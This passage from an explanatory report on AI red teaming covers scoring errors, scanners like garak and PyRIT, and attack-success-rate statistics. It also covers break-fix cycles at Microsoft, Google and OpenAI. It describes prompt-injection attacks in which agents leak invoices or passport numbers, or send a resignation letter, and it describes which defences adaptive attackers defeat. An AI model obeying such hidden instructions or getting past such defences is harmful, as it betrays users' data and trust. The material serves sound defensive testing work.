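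The gap fits the team's warning that models are less reliable judges in cybersecurity than on topics such as hate speech. Some of it may come from disagreement among the human raters, because the measure includes their agreement with each other as well as with the model, and Microsoft doesn't report the human-only figure alongside it. The test sets behind its true-or-false results cover eight categories, including bias, privacy and self-harm. None is devoted to medicine or weapons of mass destruction, so the warning about those areas still depends on the testers' experience.

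RAND reports a more encouraging result from tests of five models on data that included biology questions. In several cases, a model that graded with a single scoring guide was at least as accurate as non-expert human graders. This is consistent with Microsoft's experience, since its testers needed experts because non-experts couldn't judge the answers either.

Microsoft treats each combination of model, instructions and settings as a separate scorer and records its results separately. Two of its scorers were of the same type and used GPT-4o with the same randomness setting, yet one caught 70% of the real successes and the other 55%, probably because their instructions differed. Naming only the model, as in "GPT-4o judged the answers", therefore omits information readers need.

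### How scoring errors distort the results

Even a good scorer can produce misleading results when real successes are rare. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 attempts, of which 20 succeed. The scorer catches 90% of those, or 18. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 980 failures, which adds 49. The tool reports 67 successes, of which only 18 are real, and a success rate of 6.7% instead of the true 2%.

Two of the scorers Microsoft measured would do worse on the same 1,000 attempts. One asks GPT-4o whether the answer achieved the goal. The other asks it only whether the answer is a refusal, and counts everything else as a success. Microsoft doesn't list their false-alarm rates, but they can be calculated from the figures it does list.

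| Scorer | Real successes caught | False alarms among failures | Successes reported | Real ones among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 5% | 67 | 18 |
| Microsoft's direct question | 70% | about 8% | about 95 | 14 |
| Microsoft's refusal check | 96% | about 28% | about 300 | 19 |

On Microsoft's own test set, 89% of the successes reported by the direct question were real, as were 76% of those reported by the refusal check. These figures are much higher than the projected ones because nearly half the answers in the test set were real successes. When only 20 in 1,000 are, there are far more failed attacks to mistake for successes. The projection is rough, since the false-alarm rate depends on how a product fails to comply. The refusal check will seldom be wrong about a product that always refuses plainly, but it will count many harmless answers as successes if the product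 tends to change the subject.

Scoring errors also hide progress. If a repair cut the real successes in the invented example from 20 to 10, the number reported by the tool would fall only from 67 to about 59, and the product team might conclude that the repair had hardly worked.

A person can remove the false alarms by reading the 67 flagged answers instead of all 1,000. But the two successes the scorer missed are among the 933 answers it rejected, and someone who read 100 of those at random would have only about a 20% chance of finding at least one.

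In a conversation, scoring errors can change the attack itself, because a score of "true" ends it. If the scorer has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each turn, independent of the others, an attack that would otherwise run for ten turns has about a 40% chance of stopping early. The tool then records a success that didn't happen, and nobody learns whether a later message would have worked. When the scorer misses a real success, the attacking model may abandon the approach that worked.

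Microsoft advises testers to choose a scorer based on which kind of mistake would be worse. A red team that reads every flagged conversation might accept the refusal check because it misses little. A company that used the same scores to block releases automatically would block many harmless ones.

### Fixed lists and adaptive attackers

NVIDIA's open-source scanner garak automates a simpler kind of test. Its probes send prompts to a system, and its detectors analyse the answers. *garak* (2024) compares the tool to Nmap, which finds computers on a network by sending packets and analysing what comes back. Generators connect garak to the system under test, buffs alter prompts before they reach the system, and a harness selects the probes and passes the answers to the right detectors. The paper presents garak as a tool for penetration testers working interactively and for security staff who want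 to check new models automatically, since many security teams have little experience with AI.

A scanner with fixed probes would send the marmalade chatbot the same few hundred prompts it sends to every other product. If one prompt drew out the clue about oranges, the scanner would record the answer and move on, whereas an adaptive attacker would follow up by asking about toast. But a product team can run the fixed list after every update, and if a prompt that used to fail now succeeds, the team knows something has changed. The list also doesn't require an uncensored model to write the attacks.

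Passing a scan is weak evidence of safety, however, because the developers may have trained the model to refuse those prompts. Nasr and colleagues used an adaptive search that often succeeded against a model on which a fixed attack had always failed. Adaptive attacks cost more and are harder to repeat exactly, because the attacking model may write different prompts the next time.

Choosing a tool doesn't commit a tester to one method. PyRIT can also send fixed lists of prompts, and Microsoft's *PyRIT* describes both a command-line scanner for repeatable tests and a graphical interface for exploring a system by hand. A sensible tester would run the fixed list first, because it takes fewer resources, and then use adaptive attacks on whatever withstands it.

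### What PyRIT misses in agents

The most detailed outside assessment of PyRIT is *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*, which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published in June 2026 with the OWASP AI Exchange, another security group. The assessment found PyRIT strong at sending prompts in bulk, holding adaptive conversations and keeping records. The main gap is that PyRIT scores what an agent writes without observing what the agent does with its tools.

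*Agentic AI Red Teaming* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), an article on the same work, gives the example of an agent that replies that it will disable the firewall. PyRIT can score the reply but doesn't check whether the agent called the firewall's controls, so the score is a false alarm if the agent did nothing. The opposite case is more dangerous. The agent in Microsoft's finance example gave an ordinary answer while it leaked the invoices, and a scorer that read only the answer would have missed the leak. The alliance recommends recording the agent's tool calls and comparing them with what it says.

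The assessment lists other gaps:

- PyRIT doesn't track an agent's internal state, such as what it has stored in memory.
- It has no built-in way to detect behaviour that drifts over a long task.
- It doesn't test how several agents act together.
- It exports its records but produces no finished report, so users have to write their own analysis.

The alliance also found PyRIT hard for beginners. Users have to find an attacking model that won't refuse the work and a scorer that judges the answers well, and they may have to build their own connection to the agent.

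The alliance puts PyRIT's coverage at 80% for testing agents through prompts and 40% for validating whole systems, for example, but doesn't explain how it calculated these figures, so they are best read as opinions. Its complaint that PyRIT connects directly to little beyond OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure looks out of date, because Microsoft now lists connections to Anthropic, Google and Amazon services, and a way to operate applications through a browser. The point about tool calls is more serious, though PyRIT's users can write their own targets and scorers and could use them to feed in an agent's logs.

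The assessment's proposed measurements are weaker than its analysis. Its test plan uses 20 single-message prompts for each of two attacks and aims for a success rate below 5%, but even if all 20 prompts for an attack failed, the true rate could be as high as about 14%. The plan lists 18 and 19 refusals out of 20, but under a heading about the expected output format, so these are probably examples and not measurements.

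The test for memory poisoning also omits the most important part of the attack, which is getting the agent to store an instruction and obey it later, as Bryan and colleagues did with an email assistant. The test's 20 prompts only tell the agent that it remembers some permission, such as permission to skip security audits. An agent could refuse all of them and still be vulnerable to this attack.

Microsoft sells its customers a more packaged tool that closes part of the gap. Microsoft (2025) describes the AI Red Teaming Agent, which it was offering as a public preview in November of that year within Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. The tool uses PyRIT and more than 20 attack strategies, and customers can run it without writing code. It has four tests for agents:

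| Test | How the tool runs it | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data leakage | Asks for private data, openly or in disguise, while the agent uses simulated services filled with invented records | The answer contains data in a sensitive format, even if the agent made it up |
| Prohibited actions | Writes attacks to fit the agent's tools and the customer's list of forbidden actions | The agent's answers or the output of its tool calls break the customer's policy |
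| Task adherence | Tries to make the agent misunderstand its goal, break a rule or skip a step | The agent departs from the task or its limits |
| Indirect prompt injection | Hides an attack in an email or document that a simulated tool returns to the agent | The agent carries out the hidden instruction |

The leakage test would count an invented bank account number as a leak, which is cautious but will produce findings in which no customer's data was at risk. Microsoft supplies a draft list of prohibited actions and requires a person to confirm it before the test runs. This confirmation matters because an action such as changing a password may be an agent's job at one company and forbidden at another.

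Simulated services also make the tests safe, since an agent that falls for an attack can't harm anyone. The tests can show that an agent would try to send out a customer's records, but not whether the company's real permissions would stop it.

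## Red teaming compared with systematic measurement

Automated tools produce percentages as well as individual failures, and readers can easily mistake a percentage for a measure of how safe a product is. The third of Bullwinkel and colleagues' eight lessons is that AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking. A benchmark uses fixed prompts and a fixed scoring method, so people can use it to compare models. It estimates how often a model fails in known ways, while red teamers look for new kinds of failure.

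Bullwinkel and colleagues give two reasons benchmarks can't replace red teaming. New models bring new abilities, and earlier benchmarks are based on older ideas of harm. For example, the team had no existing test for the persuasive skills it explored with its voice scammer. Harm also depends on where people use a product, so no single set of prompts can suit every application. However, red teaming takes much more human effort, and its results are harder to compare.

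### Who finds, who counts and who repairs

Microsoft organises its work on AI risk under four headings taken from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST): govern, map, measure and manage. Red teaming is part of mapping. The table shows how the process applies to one problem, an image generator that draws only men as chief executives.

| Stage | Who does it | What they do about the chief executives |
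|---|---|---|
| Map | The AI red team; customers, researchers and product staff also report problems | Notice the pattern and record the prompts that produced it |
| Measure | Hanna Wallach's team at Microsoft Research, with others | Define stereotyping, label many pictures and estimate how often it occurs |
| Manage | Product teams | Change the model, its instructions or its filters |
| Measure again | Wallach's team | Check that the change worked |
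| Govern | Company leaders and a central review before release | Decide whether the product is ready |

The hardest part of measuring may be defining what to measure. In *Measurement is the key to helping keep AI on track*, Ray describes how Wallach's team borrows from linguistics and the social sciences to turn a vague idea such as "demeaning" into something that people can label consistently. Microsoft calls this step systematization. When the team studied unfairness to people with disabilities, it first worked out what fair representation would mean and consulted community leaders. The researchers label and score answers, from both simulated and real conversations, only after this work is done.

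Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* advises customers to finish a first round of manual red teaming before they measure anything. A team that measures first can count only the harms it has already thought of. The document recommends that testers begin without a list of harms, write one from what they find, and use it to guide later rounds. Microsoft says it followed this order with Bing Chat, where the red team's findings informed both the measurements and the fixes before release.

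The division between red teaming and measurement is less strict in practice. Microsoft's red team did some counting when it generated 50 pictures for each prompt in its bias test. The guide and Ray's account also deal mainly with harmful content, whereas a security flaw such as the outdated video software needs repair however few uploads it affects.

### What fifty attempts can show

Suppose that an email with hidden instructions gets a copilot to display a malicious link with probability p each time somebody asks for a summary. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the attack fails k times in a row is (1 − p)^k. The chance that it works at least once is therefore:

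1 − (1 − p)^k

If an attack on the copilot has a 2% chance of working on each attempt, a tester who makes 50 attempts has about a 64% chance of seeing it work at least once. More than a third of such testers would never see it work and might report that the copilot had resisted the attack. A scammer who can send 50 emails has the same chance of at least one success. A report could therefore accurately give the success rate as 2% per attempt or about 64% over 50 attempts.

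If all 50 attempts fail, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as about 5.8%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. This limit is the solution to (1 − p)^50 = 0.05, since a higher rate would produce 50 straight failures less than 5% of the time. If the copilot summarised a million such emails at that rate, it would display about 58,000 malicious links. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take almost 3,000 attempts without a success.

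Both figures describe one prompt sent repeatedly to one version of the product with the same settings, so neither applies to prompts that nobody tried. Fifty clean results for instructions in white lettering, or a thousand more, are no evidence about whether the same instructions would work in a calendar invitation, in Welsh, or split across three emails.

Using 50 different prompts helps only if they are a random sample from some larger set. If the tester drew them at random from malicious emails that customers had received, the 5.8% limit would apply to emails of that kind. But red teamers write the prompts they think will work, and nobody has a list of all possible attacks to sample from. The attempts are also not independent if the prompts are 50 rewordings of one idea. A filter that catches the first will probably catch most of the others, so the 50 results may give little more information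 than one.

### Why success rates from different teams don't compare

The same arithmetic can distort comparisons of attack success rates. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that these comparisons often don't support conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger. They compare this to a drug trial, where a new treatment can't be judged better just because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one.

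They say a comparison of two rates is meaningful only if it meets two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the rates estimate quantities worth comparing, which two-year and three-year survival are not. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures the quantity it is meant to measure.

The first condition often fails because "attack success rate" is a misleading name. Papers usually report the share of goals an attacker reached, such as the share of 100 forbidden requests that the model eventually answered. The result then depends on how many tries the attacker had at each request. In this invented example, ten of the 100 requests succeed 20% of the time, 30 succeed 2% of the time and 60 never succeed. Three teams test the same model and make no mistakes:

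| Tries per request | Success rate the team would report, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 3% |
| 50 | About 29% |
| 392 | About 40% |

Researchers reported that their method, Generation Exploitation, succeeded 89% of the time against a version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, while the gradient-based attack GCG succeeded 31% of the time. Generation Exploitation varies the settings that control how a model picks its words. The researchers generated eight answers at each of 49 settings and used another model to choose the most promising of the 392 answers. For GCG, they ran 500 steps of optimisation and then generated one answer. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a request with only a 1% chance of success per answer would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. They suggest a fairer test would also give GCG 392 tries, using the intermediate prompts from its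 500 steps.

They also reran part of the experiment, generating 49 answers to each of 100 requests at every setting. The chance that a single answer would comply stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the answers are). But the chance of at least one success in 49 rose with temperature. This can happen because the same average can come from different spreads of successes across requests. If 20 requests always succeed and 80 never do, the rate is 20% however often the attacker tries. If every request succeeds 20% of the time, the rate for a single try is still 20%, but nearly every request will succeed at least once in 49 tries. A higher temperature moved the model towards the second case.

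In another test, the researchers sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods, the best reached 88% against the same model with about 50 tries, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is not exact. The result still supports Microsoft's preference for trying simple attacks first, because repeating a request is about the simplest attack possible.

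The second condition, validity, fails when the prompts or the judge are faulty. Some of those 160 "harmful" requests were harmless, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. The earlier study reported that jailbreaks for political activities, a subject OpenAI's policy restricted, succeeded more than 80% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category and found that answering would clearly break the policy in one case and clearly not in two. The other seven were borderline, so a model that answered all ten would have looked very unsafe while clearly breaking the policy only once.

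Judges can mislead even when two teams use the same one, because a judge may make different mistakes on different systems. If a scorer makes mistakes at a constant rate, then on average:

reported rate = (share of real successes caught × true rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate))

In the paper's example, attacks succeed 50% of the time against each of two systems, and the judge classifies about 80% of each system's answers correctly. But the measured success rates are 60% for the first system and 46% for the second. These figures imply that the judge flags 90% of the real successes on the first system and 76% on the second, with false alarm rates of 30% and 16%. A company that knew only the judge's overall accuracy would conclude that the second system was safer.

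Changing the judge can reverse which of two models appears more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that a rule-based judge found successful 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT judged the answers, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

All six researchers work for Microsoft, and one of them, Wallach, runs a measurement team, so they have a professional interest in the argument. Their experiments are easy to check, though, because they used public prompts and downloadable models. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the 83% is weak evidence about current products, but the arithmetic applies to any model whose answers vary.

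The criticism also applies to figures from the companies' own testers. Bryan and colleagues' poisoned email made an assistant forward messages in four cases out of ten, with one try each. Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded in 69% of 29 scenarios, with up to 800 queries for each. Those numbers don't show which system was weaker. To make such figures comparable, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers define success in each study, state what population of goals their prompts represent, and describe the conditions, including the attacker's resources. They also want judges' error rates reported separately for each system and attack. Detailed logs matter too, because readers usually can't work out a one-try rate from a paper that gives only the best of 50 tries.

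### An interview study of people who attack models

NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* argues that red teaming isn't meant to quantify security. Testers want to know whether a failure is possible, and producing it once shows that it is. The post's account of how red teamers work comes from *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, an interview study by Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) that PLOS One published in January 2025. Derczynski works for NVIDIA.

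The researchers held video interviews with 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. They started with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each one to suggest others. Participants included Microsoft and Google employees, academics, an artist and a cannabis farm inventory worker. The interviewers also asked people to share their screens and attack a model while explaining what they were doing.

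The interviews produced 1,603 minutes of video. The researchers used grounded theory, a method for building an explanation from what people say when there is no established theory to test. They marked more than 2,000 passages with 265 labels, grouped the labels, and revised the groups as they compared interviews. They stopped recruiting when new interviews added little. From this they derived five characteristics of red teaming language models:

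- **It seeks limits.** People try to get a model to do what its makers didn't want.
- **It isn't malicious.** Participants said they had no interest in doing harm, and many were simply curious.
- **It is manual.** People write the prompts themselves.
- **It is a team effort.** Even hobbyists with no formal team borrow and adapt one another's prompts.
- **It needs an alchemist's mindset.** People mix things and see what happens, often without knowing why something works.

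The researchers' choice of subject partly explains two of the five. They were interested in handwritten prompts and recruited people who shared their attacks openly, so they were unlikely to meet criminals or people who relied on automated attacks. "Manual" also describes the whole field less well now that Microsoft's testers use PyRIT to run thousands of attacks. Most participants weren't professional red teamers, and only four called their work red teaming, while six called it prompt engineering. One interviewee also helped the researchers analyse the data. Inie and colleagues call the study a snapshot and say that many of the techniques no longer work on the most popular models.

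The study helps explain why red-team results seldom yield a rate. Most participants had no organised way of recording their prompts or the model's answers, though many thought they should have one. Someone who saves only screenshots of successes can't later work out how many attempts they made. One participant described people who regenerate an answer to one prompt 100 times, get 12 toxic replies and declare the model "12% toxic". That figure may be accurate for the prompt, but it is very weak evidence about the model as a whole.

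### Is a finding without a rate just an anecdote?

Sarah Bird, Microsoft's chief product officer of responsible AI, made the case for measurement to Ray by asking, "How will we know if our mitigations and solutions are effective unless we measure?" If a red team finds twelve failures in March and five in September, the product may have improved, or the testers may have had less time. Vivid examples can also distort priorities, because an appalling answer that took an expert three hours to extract may get more attention than a dull error that affects one customer in fifty. Microsoft's planning guide warns people reading red-team reports not to treat examples as a sign of how common a harm is.

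That argument is strong when somebody wants to rank two products or claim that a repair worked, but it is a weak reason to ignore a finding. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt from their criticism red teaming that serves as an "existence proof", which shows that a failure can happen without estimating how often. A tester can also indicate how serious a finding is without a rate. NVIDIA suggests looking at the effort involved, since a harmful answer to a single sentence is often more worrying than one that took a long, manipulative conversation. Inie and colleagues add that the effort required is less reassuring for some harms, such as a leak of private data, which exposes the data even if it takes twenty turns of goading.

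A perfect benchmark score, like a perfect result on a scan that uses fixed prompts, doesn't show that a model is secure, although NVIDIA notes that a low score does show that it has weaknesses. A benchmark can also hide a mistake that would be obvious in a single example. Anyone who read the exchange about dating apps would see that nothing had gone wrong, but when it is counted in a success rate of 80%, it looks like evidence of danger.

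A single documented failure is enough to start a repair, but a company needs systematic measurement to say how common the failure is or whether the repair reduced it. Neither red teaming nor measurement can show that a product is free of a kind of harm, because both leave some prompts untried.

### Turning a finding into a benchmark item

The two methods meet when a team turns a red-team finding into a test that others can repeat. The companies describe this only in outline, but for the email copilot it might take five steps:

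1. The tester saves the email, the summary, and the version and settings of the copilot. Microsoft's guide recommends recording an identifier for each exchange, if one is available, so that others can reproduce it.
2. The measurement staff define the failure, for example as a summary containing a link that came from text the user couldn't see.
3. They write variants with other senders, languages and hiding places. They also add harmless emails with genuine links, so that a copilot that deletes every link doesn't get full marks.
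4. They choose a scorer and compare its verdicts with those of human reviewers.
5. They decide how many times to send each email, then run the set on the current copilot to get a rate for later comparison.

The third step extends the result beyond a single trick, but only if the testers understand why the first email worked. If they think the copilot failed because of the white lettering, they will write 50 emails in pale colours, but if they realise that it follows instructions from any sender, they will also write some in plain black text.

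NVIDIA uses garak, its open-source scanner, to store exploits that its testers find and to test other models with them. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* describes a similar tool, RAMPART, which turns red-team findings into tests that developers can repeat as a system changes.

Some findings are harder to turn into repeatable measurements. In the test with a distressed user, what the tester typed next depended on what the chatbot had just said, so a fixed list of messages would soon stop making sense. Microsoft's evaluation service for customers instead uses a model to play the user and rate the replies, and experts regularly check the ratings. The result depends partly on how well that model imitates a person, and a model that stops too early would make the chatbot look safer than it is.

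Publishing the items lets developers train on them, but if a company keeps them private, outsiders can't check its score.

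## Break-fix cycles and raising the attacker's cost

A company that knows how often an attack works still has to decide what success rate is acceptable. The last of Microsoft's eight lessons, that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete, implies that zero isn't realistic. Bullwinkel and colleagues object to treating AI safety as a technical problem that engineers will one day solve. As an example of this attitude, they cite the phrase "revolutionary engineering and scientific breakthroughs" on the website of Safe Superintelligence, a company co-founded by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever.

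Part of their argument comes from ordinary computer security, where nobody expects a perfect system. People make mistakes, and an attacker with enough money can usually get in, so defenders try to make an attack cost more than it earns. The rest of the argument is specific to language models. Researchers have argued, from theory and experiments, that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will elicit it. Training a model to refuse can therefore make a jailbreak harder to find but can't rule one out. The theory doesn't show how long an attacker would have to search, and defenders can make the search longer.

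Bullwinkel and colleagues discuss two ways of raising the attacker's cost. A company can go through break-fix cycles, in which it repeatedly attacks a system and repairs what broke. Governments can require strict security practices and punish attackers.

### The price of one success

Suppose each attempt costs an attacker c and works with probability p, independently of the others. He needs 1/p attempts on average, so:

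cost per success = c / p

If an attempt costs an attacker $0.10 and works 20% of the time, each success costs $0.50 on average. If a repair lowers the success rate to 0.5%, the attacker needs 200 attempts on average, which cost $20. An attacker who gains $5 from each success would go from making $4.50 per success to losing $15, and would probably stop.

If an attacker gains $10,000 from a success and each attempt costs him 10 cents, the company would have to push the success rate below one in 100,000 to make him lose money on average. To be confident that it had, it would need to see about 300,000 attempts without a success. Reducing what he can gain is often easier, for example by limiting how much money an agent can send without a person's approval.

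The formula leaves out detection, so it understates how much a low attack success rate helps the defender. Suppose each failed attempt has a 1% chance of getting the attacker's account closed. The attacker's chance of succeeding before that happens is about 96% if each attempt has a 20% success rate, but only about 33% if the rate is 0.5%.

The formula also leaves out other things that favour the attacker. It counts a separate cost for every success, but an attacker who has found an email that works can send it to thousands of people for almost nothing. It also treats p as fixed, although an attacker who studies each refusal will get better at avoiding the next one. Some attackers, such as the Amazon Q hacker, aren't after money. The formula doesn't help with harm that involves no attacker, like a chatbot's cruel reply to somebody in distress.

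### Phi-3: several rounds of attack and repair

Microsoft's clearest published example of a break-fix cycle dates from 2024. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* describes how the company prepared its Phi-3 models, the smallest of which can run on a phone. Each round had five stages:

1. The developers collected examples of safe behaviour from public datasets, had GPT-4 rewrite some of the answers, and made new examples from the red team's reports.
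2. They trained the model on these examples, mixed with general ones. In supervised fine-tuning the model learns to imitate good answers, and in direct preference optimisation it learns to prefer the better of two answers.
3. They tested several versions for safety and general quality, and chose candidates for release.
4. Microsoft's AI red team, working independently of the developers, attacked the candidates.
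5. The developers used the test results and the red team's findings to decide what the next round of training should address.

The developers often alternated between training and testing before giving the red team a model to attack. The red team then played the low-skilled and intermediate adversaries, using PyRIT to have GPT-4 conduct some of the longer conversations. They checked the automated scores by hand and corrected any errors.

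After "several rounds", the models produced 75% less harmful content on average when Microsoft tested them on prompts the red team had used. By the cost formula, a drop in the attack success rate from 20% to 5% would raise the cost per successful attack from $0.50 to $2. That is a real improvement, but it would deter only an attacker with very little to gain.

The 75% figure may also overstate how well the cycle worked. The red team's findings shaped the training examples, so the models may have trained on prompts similar to those in the test. On a separate automated jailbreak test, the three Phi-3 models gave at least mildly harmful answers 10.7% to 12.3% of the time, against 15% for the earlier Phi-2. That gap is much smaller, although Phi-2 is a different model and only a rough baseline.

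Microsoft says the cycle dealt with many more risks than a single round of training typically can. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't give the number of rounds or the results after each, so readers can't tell when further rounds stopped being worth the effort. Some weaknesses remained in the next generation, where testers could still use role-play to get Phi-3.5-MoE to produce harmful content.

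### Google's automated attacks on Gemini

Google has published much more detailed figures for indirect prompt injection against Gemini, its family of AI models. *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* described the test in January 2025, and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reported the results that May.

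In the basic test, an assistant can read and send email, and its conversation with an invented user contains a passport number. The user asks for a summary of the latest email, which the attacker wrote. The attack succeeds only if the assistant uses the email tool to send the passport number to the attacker. Because a real attacker wouldn't know what the user had said earlier, the researchers developed each malicious text on one set of conversations and tested it on 500 others. A text with a high success rate would therefore work unchanged on many users.

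Google built four automated attackers:

- **Actor Critic** has one model write a malicious text. The target returns the probability that the attack will work, and a second model suggests improvements.
- **Beam Search** starts with a blunt request for the data and adds random tokens, keeping those that make success more likely. Google found it more efficient than GCG, the gradient-based method.
- **TAP** sees only the target's answers and builds on the most promising attempts. If the assistant opens an email to the attacker but leaves out the passport number, TAP treats that as closer to success than an unrelated answer.
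- **Linear Generation** takes attacks that have already worked and writes thousands of variations, which Google used mainly as training material.

In every scenario, at least one of the first three attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time against Gemini 2.0 Flash without any added defences. Finding a highly successful text cost less than $10. Google's products have further safeguards, so customers would face a lower rate.

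The researchers then tried eight defences in a scenario with the malicious text in a calendar invitation. They first reused attacks developed against the undefended model, then let the attackers adapt to each defence. The table shows the best result any of the three attackers achieved.

| Defence | How it works | Attack developed without the defence | Attack developed against it |
|---|---|---|---|
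| Examples | Shows the model sample attacks before it reads the invitation | 68% | 98% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text with special tokens | 75% | 82% |
| Paraphrasing | Has another model reword the invitation | 77% | 95% |
| Warning | Tells the model, after the invitation, not to reveal private data | 6% | 11% |
| Perplexity filter | Blocks text that looks statistically odd | 99.8% | 75% |
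| Self-reflection | Asks the same model whether an attack has taken place | 44% | 66% |
| Outside-text check | Asks another model whether the answer obeys the invitation | 68% | 15% |
| User-request check | Asks another model whether the answer fits what the user asked | 0.4% | 3% |

Most of the defences failed badly against at least one kind of attack. Spotlighting did little here, and Nasr and colleagues also got past it in later experiments. The warning was far more effective than the examples, and the main difference between them is that the model reads the warning last, so the position of an instruction seems to matter a great deal.

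Two defences unexpectedly look better against attackers who adapted to them. Shi and colleagues suspect that these defences made it hard for the attacker to tell whether a change had helped, so its search went badly even though the model was still vulnerable. Adaptive attacks succeeded against the outside-text check only 15% of the time, but an attack developed elsewhere succeeded 68% of the time. A careful tester therefore has to run both kinds of attack and rely on the worse result.

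The user-request check probably held up because it never sees the attacker's text, so the attacker can't address it directly. But Shi and colleagues warn that the classifiers and the warning likely overfit to this simple test, where the attacker needs just one extra action. The check would face harder decisions in an assistant that does more varied work.

### What adversarial training achieved

Google also trained Gemini 2.5 on the attacks, a method called adversarial training. The developers collected conversations in which an attack had worked and used the warning to help produce a better answer to each. They kept only the answers that did what the user had asked, then trained the model to give them. The training included attacks through email but not through calendar events, so the calendar results show how well the training generalized to another tool.

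| Attack | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report that attack success rates fell by an average of about 47%, which the figures in the table show to be percentage points. Most of the reduction comes from Beam Search, because the new model almost always ignored its random tokens. An attacker would choose TAP, though, and its success rate in the calendar scenario fell by only 5.4 points. That makes a success about 6% more expensive under the cost formula.

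Shi and colleagues ran 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, and the success rate fell from 92% on that model to 18% on Gemini 2.5. They say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had not also tested it with new, adaptive attacks. Even the adaptive tests may overstate its robustness, because the researchers used the same attack methods in training and testing. It is unknown how well the model resists methods that nobody at Google has thought of.

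Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 lowered TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the warning, the rate for Gemini 2.0 was 10.8%, so most of the protection came from the warning and a smaller part from the training. But a general warning against revealing private data could also stop an assistant from sending a passport number to a travel agent when the user wants it to.

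Even a 6.2% success rate would be attractive to an attacker who can reuse the same text. Suppose that finding a text that gets past both defences costs $1,000, a hundred times Google's upper figure for the undefended model. If 10,000 assistants read it, about 620 will obey, at a cost to the attacker of about $1.60 each. The company's best chance is to notice the text after the first few dozen cases and block it everywhere, which the formula doesn't account for.

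### OpenAI's loop for the Atlas browser

OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent mode, in which the model looks at pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. Fortune (2025) reported in October that people had already posted successful prompt injections against it. One used buttons that secretly copied text to the clipboard. OpenAI had said it was building systems to detect and block attack campaigns quickly.

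OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post from December, describes a loop that runs from discovery to patch:

1. OpenAI trained a language model by reinforcement learning to attack the browser agent. The attacking model proposes a malicious text for the agent to come across.
2. A simulator shows how the agent would respond, including its reasoning and every action. The attacking model revises its text and tries again, several times if necessary.
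3. When this produces a new kind of successful attack, OpenAI trains an updated agent to ignore it, concentrating on the attacks that the current agent falls for.
4. The records of the attack also show what to change outside the model, such as the monitoring or the safety instructions in the prompt.
5. OpenAI releases the new agent to users and continues attacking.

OpenAI sent a newly trained agent to all Atlas users shortly before the post, in response to a class of attacks found this way. Staff can also add to the loop any techniques they see real attackers using.

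OpenAI's attacking model has an advantage over outsiders because it can read the agent's reasoning, which the company doesn't show to the public. Google measured only whether an assistant would make one wrong tool call, while OpenAI says its attacker can steer an agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. Some of the attacker's strategies had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports.

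In OpenAI's demonstration, a user with a malicious email in their inbox asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent reads the email and instead sends the user's chief executive a resignation letter. An attacker would earn nothing from this, but the user might lose their job, so comparing the attacker's costs and earnings would badly understate the danger.

OpenAI gives no success rates from before or after the update and doesn't say how long the loop takes, so outsiders can't tell whether an attack on Atlas became 6% more expensive, as TAP did in Google's calendar test, or a hundred times more expensive. The loop addresses one problem Google found, because OpenAI keeps attacking the retrained agent instead of relying on a fixed list of attacks. But if the agent trains mainly against one automated attacker, it may become resistant mainly to that attacker's methods. Google's results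 for Beam Search and TAP show that protection can be uneven across attacks.

The company also advises users to limit the damage by keeping the agent logged out of websites when a task doesn't require an account, reading confirmation requests carefully, and giving narrow instructions. A hidden instruction can more easily influence an agent told to deal with all of a user's email than one asked to write a single reply.

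### RAMPART and Clarity

A developer who changes a copilot's instructions or gives it a new tool may also reopen a hole that the red team found a year earlier, and by then the red team may be busy with another product. In May 2026, Microsoft released RAMPART, a free testing framework meant to prevent this. *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* explains that RAMPART builds on PyRIT but is for the engineers who write a product, while PyRIT is for security researchers who attack the finished product.

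Suppose a red team has found that a hidden instruction in a document makes an agent email the company's figures to a stranger. An engineer can turn the finding into a test like this:

1. The engineer writes an adapter, a short piece of code that connects the agent to RAMPART.
2. The test puts a poisoned document where the agent will find it.
3. It sends the agent an ordinary request, such as a summary of the third-quarter reports.
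4. An evaluator checks whether the agent called the tool that sends email.
5. RAMPART repeats the test, starting a new session each time, and compares the share of safe runs with a threshold that the engineer has chosen.

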